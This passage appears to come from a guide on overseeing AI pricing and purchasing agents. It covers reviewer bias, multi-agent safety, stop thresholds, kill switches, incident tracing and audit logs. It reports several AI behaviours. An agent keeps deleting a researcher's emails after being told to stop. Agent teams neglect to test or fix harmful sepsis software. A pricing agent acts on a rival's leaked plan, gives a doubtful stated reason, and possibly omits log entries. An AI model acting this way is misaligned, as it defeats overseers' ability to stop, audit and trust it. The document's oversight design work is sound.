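Rarity makes the problem worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students missed 51.1% of them when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students didn't help, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, the majority will usually miss it too. Unlawful prices at the retailer would be 100 times rarer than the cancerous cells were. Airport baggage screeners show the same tendency, so it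 isn't limited to medical images and may apply to prices too.

Other studies suggest who is at risk:

- **Reviewers who find corrections tedious.** Beck (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
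- **Experienced professionals.** The European Commission tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). A bank can't assume that its loan officers will notice a biased agent.
- **People without relevant training, perhaps.** In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets may differ from the public in ways other than training.

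Human control can be useful in pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. With those choices, the algorithm had much less potential to raise market prices, and in some cases prices fell.

### Making human review work better

The evidence favours asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The retailer's pricing manager could therefore approve a weekly plan, such as the range of margins for kitchen goods, and see individual prices only if they are unusual. Microsoft has also argued for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*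 (2026).

The retailer can also test its reviewers by planting faults. Suppose it adds 20 invented bad prices to each day's 200 real ones and never posts them on the website. If the reviewers catch 14 of the 20, they are probably noticing about 70% of similar faults. Dividing by 0.7 to allow for the faults they miss turns the 3 ÷ n rule into roughly 4.3 ÷ n. This is one way to follow IMDA's advice to audit regularly whether human oversight is still effective.

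Planted faults may also help reviewers miss fewer faults. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20%, except in the images that gave workers feedback, where they raised it from 20% to 50%. The workers then missed fewer cancerous cells. The retailer should likewise tell its reviewers promptly which planted faults they missed, and make rejecting a price as quick as approving it.

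### When several agents share the work

A retailer's agents may not catch each other's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents can be less safe than a single agent built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to choose between a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible.

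A team of one manager and eight coding agents produced software that caught fewer cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 to 36 points for two other models, and about one and five points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps ranged from three to 17 points and Mythos Preview had the smallest, so results on one task are a poor guide to results on another.

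The main cause of the gap in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the gap in the news task less well.

Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a safety document written by the manager agent raised the gain to 32 points, enough to match a single agent. All the agents tested were Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

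The retailer could have the same problem if one agent sets the kettle's price, a second writes the advertisement and a third supplies the earlier price. Each agent could do its task correctly and the advertisement could still show a false discount. The retailer should have one agent check the finished advertisement, with the power to block it, and make a named employee responsible for that agent.

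### Deciding in advance when to stop

An employee who has to decide during an incident whether the evidence is strong enough to stop the agent will be under pressure to wait, especially if the agent is making money. The retailer should therefore set its thresholds beforehand. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

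| Alarm | Immediate response | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| One price breaks a limit or shows a false discount | Block the change and keep the last checked price | Pricing staff |
| Statistical alarms on more than 150 products in a day | Stop the agent across the shop | Duty manager |
| Average price in the weekly test cases moves by 5% | Return to the old model version or to manual approval | Pricing and compliance staff |
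| A rival's unpublished plans appear in a log | Stop the agent and preserve all records | Compliance officer and a lawyer |
| The agent reaches a system it has no permission to use | Remove all its access | Security staff |

The threshold of 150 products allows for false alarms. If a statistical check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging any product, it will wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 every day. Stopping the whole agent each time would teach staff to ignore the alarm. But a wholesale price rise could legitimately affect hundreds of products at once, so the retailer should adjust the threshold after a few months.

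**Who may stop the agent.** Any duty manager or compliance officer should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, but restarting it should require approval from both pricing and compliance. An unnecessary stop usually costs little. The retailer takes in about $250,000 a day, so if outdated prices reduce revenue by 2%, it loses around $200 an hour.

The retailer should have a switch that removes the agent's access to the price database, because telling the agent to stop may not be enough. Yan recounts a case in which an agent kept deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox after she told it to stop. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU rules already require investment firms to have a kill function for their trading algorithms. The retailer should also practise using the switch, because it may not work if nobody has tried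 it.

When a retailer stops its pricing agent, the simplest fallback is to freeze prices, which works well for a few hours. Freezing is a bad choice if the alarm concerns collusion, because a kettle frozen at $30 stays at the price that caused the concern. The retailer could instead switch to a fixed rule, such as cost plus 25%, which gives $25 for a kettle that costs $20. The rule shouldn't refer to rivals' prices. When a business stops a purchasing agent, employees need to place urgent orders themselves and check any that the agent left unfinished.

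### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose that on a Tuesday the monitoring software finds a line in the agent's reasoning trace about a rival's unannounced plan to sell its kettle for $24 from Friday. The compliance officer stops the agent, and the website switches to pricing at cost plus 25%.

Next, she preserves the evidence before anyone tries to fix the fault. She turns off automatic deletion and copies the logs, the prompt, the agent's notes and the data feeds. Normally she would also ask the vendor to keep its records, but here the vendor may be the source of the leak, and the request could give it time to destroy evidence, so she calls a lawyer first.

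The retailer should involve the lawyer on the same day, because the benefit of applying for leniency can depend on being first to report. Nobody at the retailer should contact the rival to ask what happened.

Investigators then have to trace the error both backward and forward. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trading agent that reads a false headline, stores a belief based on it and later places two orders. An investigator works back from the loss to the headline, then forward to every decision that relied on the belief. At the retailer, the investigator might trace the kettle's price back to a message that a supplier's agent sent to the purchasing agent. They might then find that the pricing agent had saved the information in its notes and used it to price 12 other products, whose prices would stay the same if the retailer corrected only the kettle's.

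Rerunning the decision can help confirm the cause, but one rerun isn't enough. In research cited by Ren and colleagues, leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. The investigator should therefore compare repeated runs with and without the message, as in the earlier check of a stated reason.

The retailer can then delete the note, block such messages, recalculate the 13 prices and test the agent again. It should record who approved each change and when. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says EU guidance expects the same of firms that use trading algorithms. The agent can restart on a few hundred products before it returns to all 5,000. If the fault had been a false discount, the retailer would also need to identify the affected customers and consider refunds.

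### A log entry that an outsider can use

All of this depends on the records. Ren and colleagues propose a good test, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, without relying on the agent's explanation. None of the studies of trading agents that they reviewed recorded everything this would take. For one change to the kettle's price, a sufficient entry might look like this:

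| What to record | Example | Who or what should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Change 8214377, 14:02:11 on 1 December 2026 | Website |
| Old, proposed and posted price | $26.00, $29.50, $28.00 | Website and limit software |
| Inputs, with source and time | Cost $20 (accounts, 06:00), stock 140 (warehouse, 14:00), rival's price $29.99 (public page, 13:58) | Data feeds |
| Notes, documents and messages | Full text of everything the model received | Software that calls the model |
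| Model and settings | Exact model version, prompt version 14, sampling settings | Software that calls the model |
| Tools used | Stock lookup, price update | Each tool |
| Stated reason | "Stock is running low" | Agent |
| Limits and approvals | $28 ceiling applied, no approval required | Limit software |
| Result | 14 sold in the next 24 hours | Sales system |

From this entry, an outsider could see that the agent tried to charge $29.50 and that the ceiling prevented it. They could also see that the agent's stated reason is doubtful, since 140 kettles would last more than a week. The agent's explanation should therefore be logged only as a claim to check.

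The last column matters because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity (whether anyone has altered it) from its completeness (whether it contains everything). A digital signature helps only with integrity. To check completeness, the retailer can compare the agent's log with the website's own record. If the website shows 20,000 price changes and the log has 19,950, the retailer needs to explain the difference of 50.

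Approvals need the same care. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says a person approves every external email. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the separate system that issues permissions has no matching approval, so the firm's statement is false. At the retailer, an approval should name the product and the exact price, and the agent shouldn't be able to create or edit approvals. Otherwise, a manager's approval of a $28 price could be applied to a $38 price.

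The retailer should keep these records for years, since competition claims can be brought long after the prices were set. Entries with the full text of long documents need more space than estimated earlier, but the retailer can store each document and prompt version once and refer to it. A lender has to be more selective because its logs contain personal data.

### Fitting the effort to the business

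A small shop can't copy the retailer's program. The table compares a minimal plan for a shop whose agent makes 200 price changes a day with a full plan for the online retailer. The hours are illustrative, not taken from a survey, and exclude the initial set-up and any full retest.

| Weekly task | Small shop | Online retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Check sampled prices | 40 prices, 20 minutes | 1,400 prices and 140 planted faults, 13 hours |
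| Look into alarms | 5 minutes a day, 35 minutes | 10 alarms a day, 17 hours |
| Review product histories | 2 products, 20 minutes | 20 products, 5 hours |
| Run screens, regret audits and fixed test cases | Use the vendor's reports, no extra time | 8 hours |
| Check vendor notices, logs and settings | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| Practise stopping and report to managers | A few minutes, averaged over the year | 2 hours |
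| **Total** | **About 1.5 hours** | **About 49 hours** |

At $40 an hour, the full plan would cost the retailer about $2,000 a week, or 0.1% of its sales. The small shop's minimal plan would cost $60 a week. If the shop sells $10,000 of goods a week, that is 0.6% of its sales, so even a minimal plan is a heavier burden for a small business.

The small shop also learns more slowly. If a week of checks found no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 7.5%. After a year without finding a fault, the shop would have checked 2,080 prices, and the highest plausible rate would be about 0.14%, or two bad prices a week. This assumes that the reviewer noticed every fault and that the agent didn't change during the year, which is unlikely. Automatic limits are therefore more important for the small shop than sampling.

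A business's size shouldn't be the only factor in how much checking it does. A small lender may need closer review than a large kettle shop because wrongly refusing someone a loan can seriously harm them. A small shop whose vendor also serves its rivals has to ask the same questions about data as a large one. If the shop can't spare 90 minutes a week for these checks, it would be better off with a fixed pricing rule, or with an agent that only recommends prices for the few products that bring in most of its revenue.
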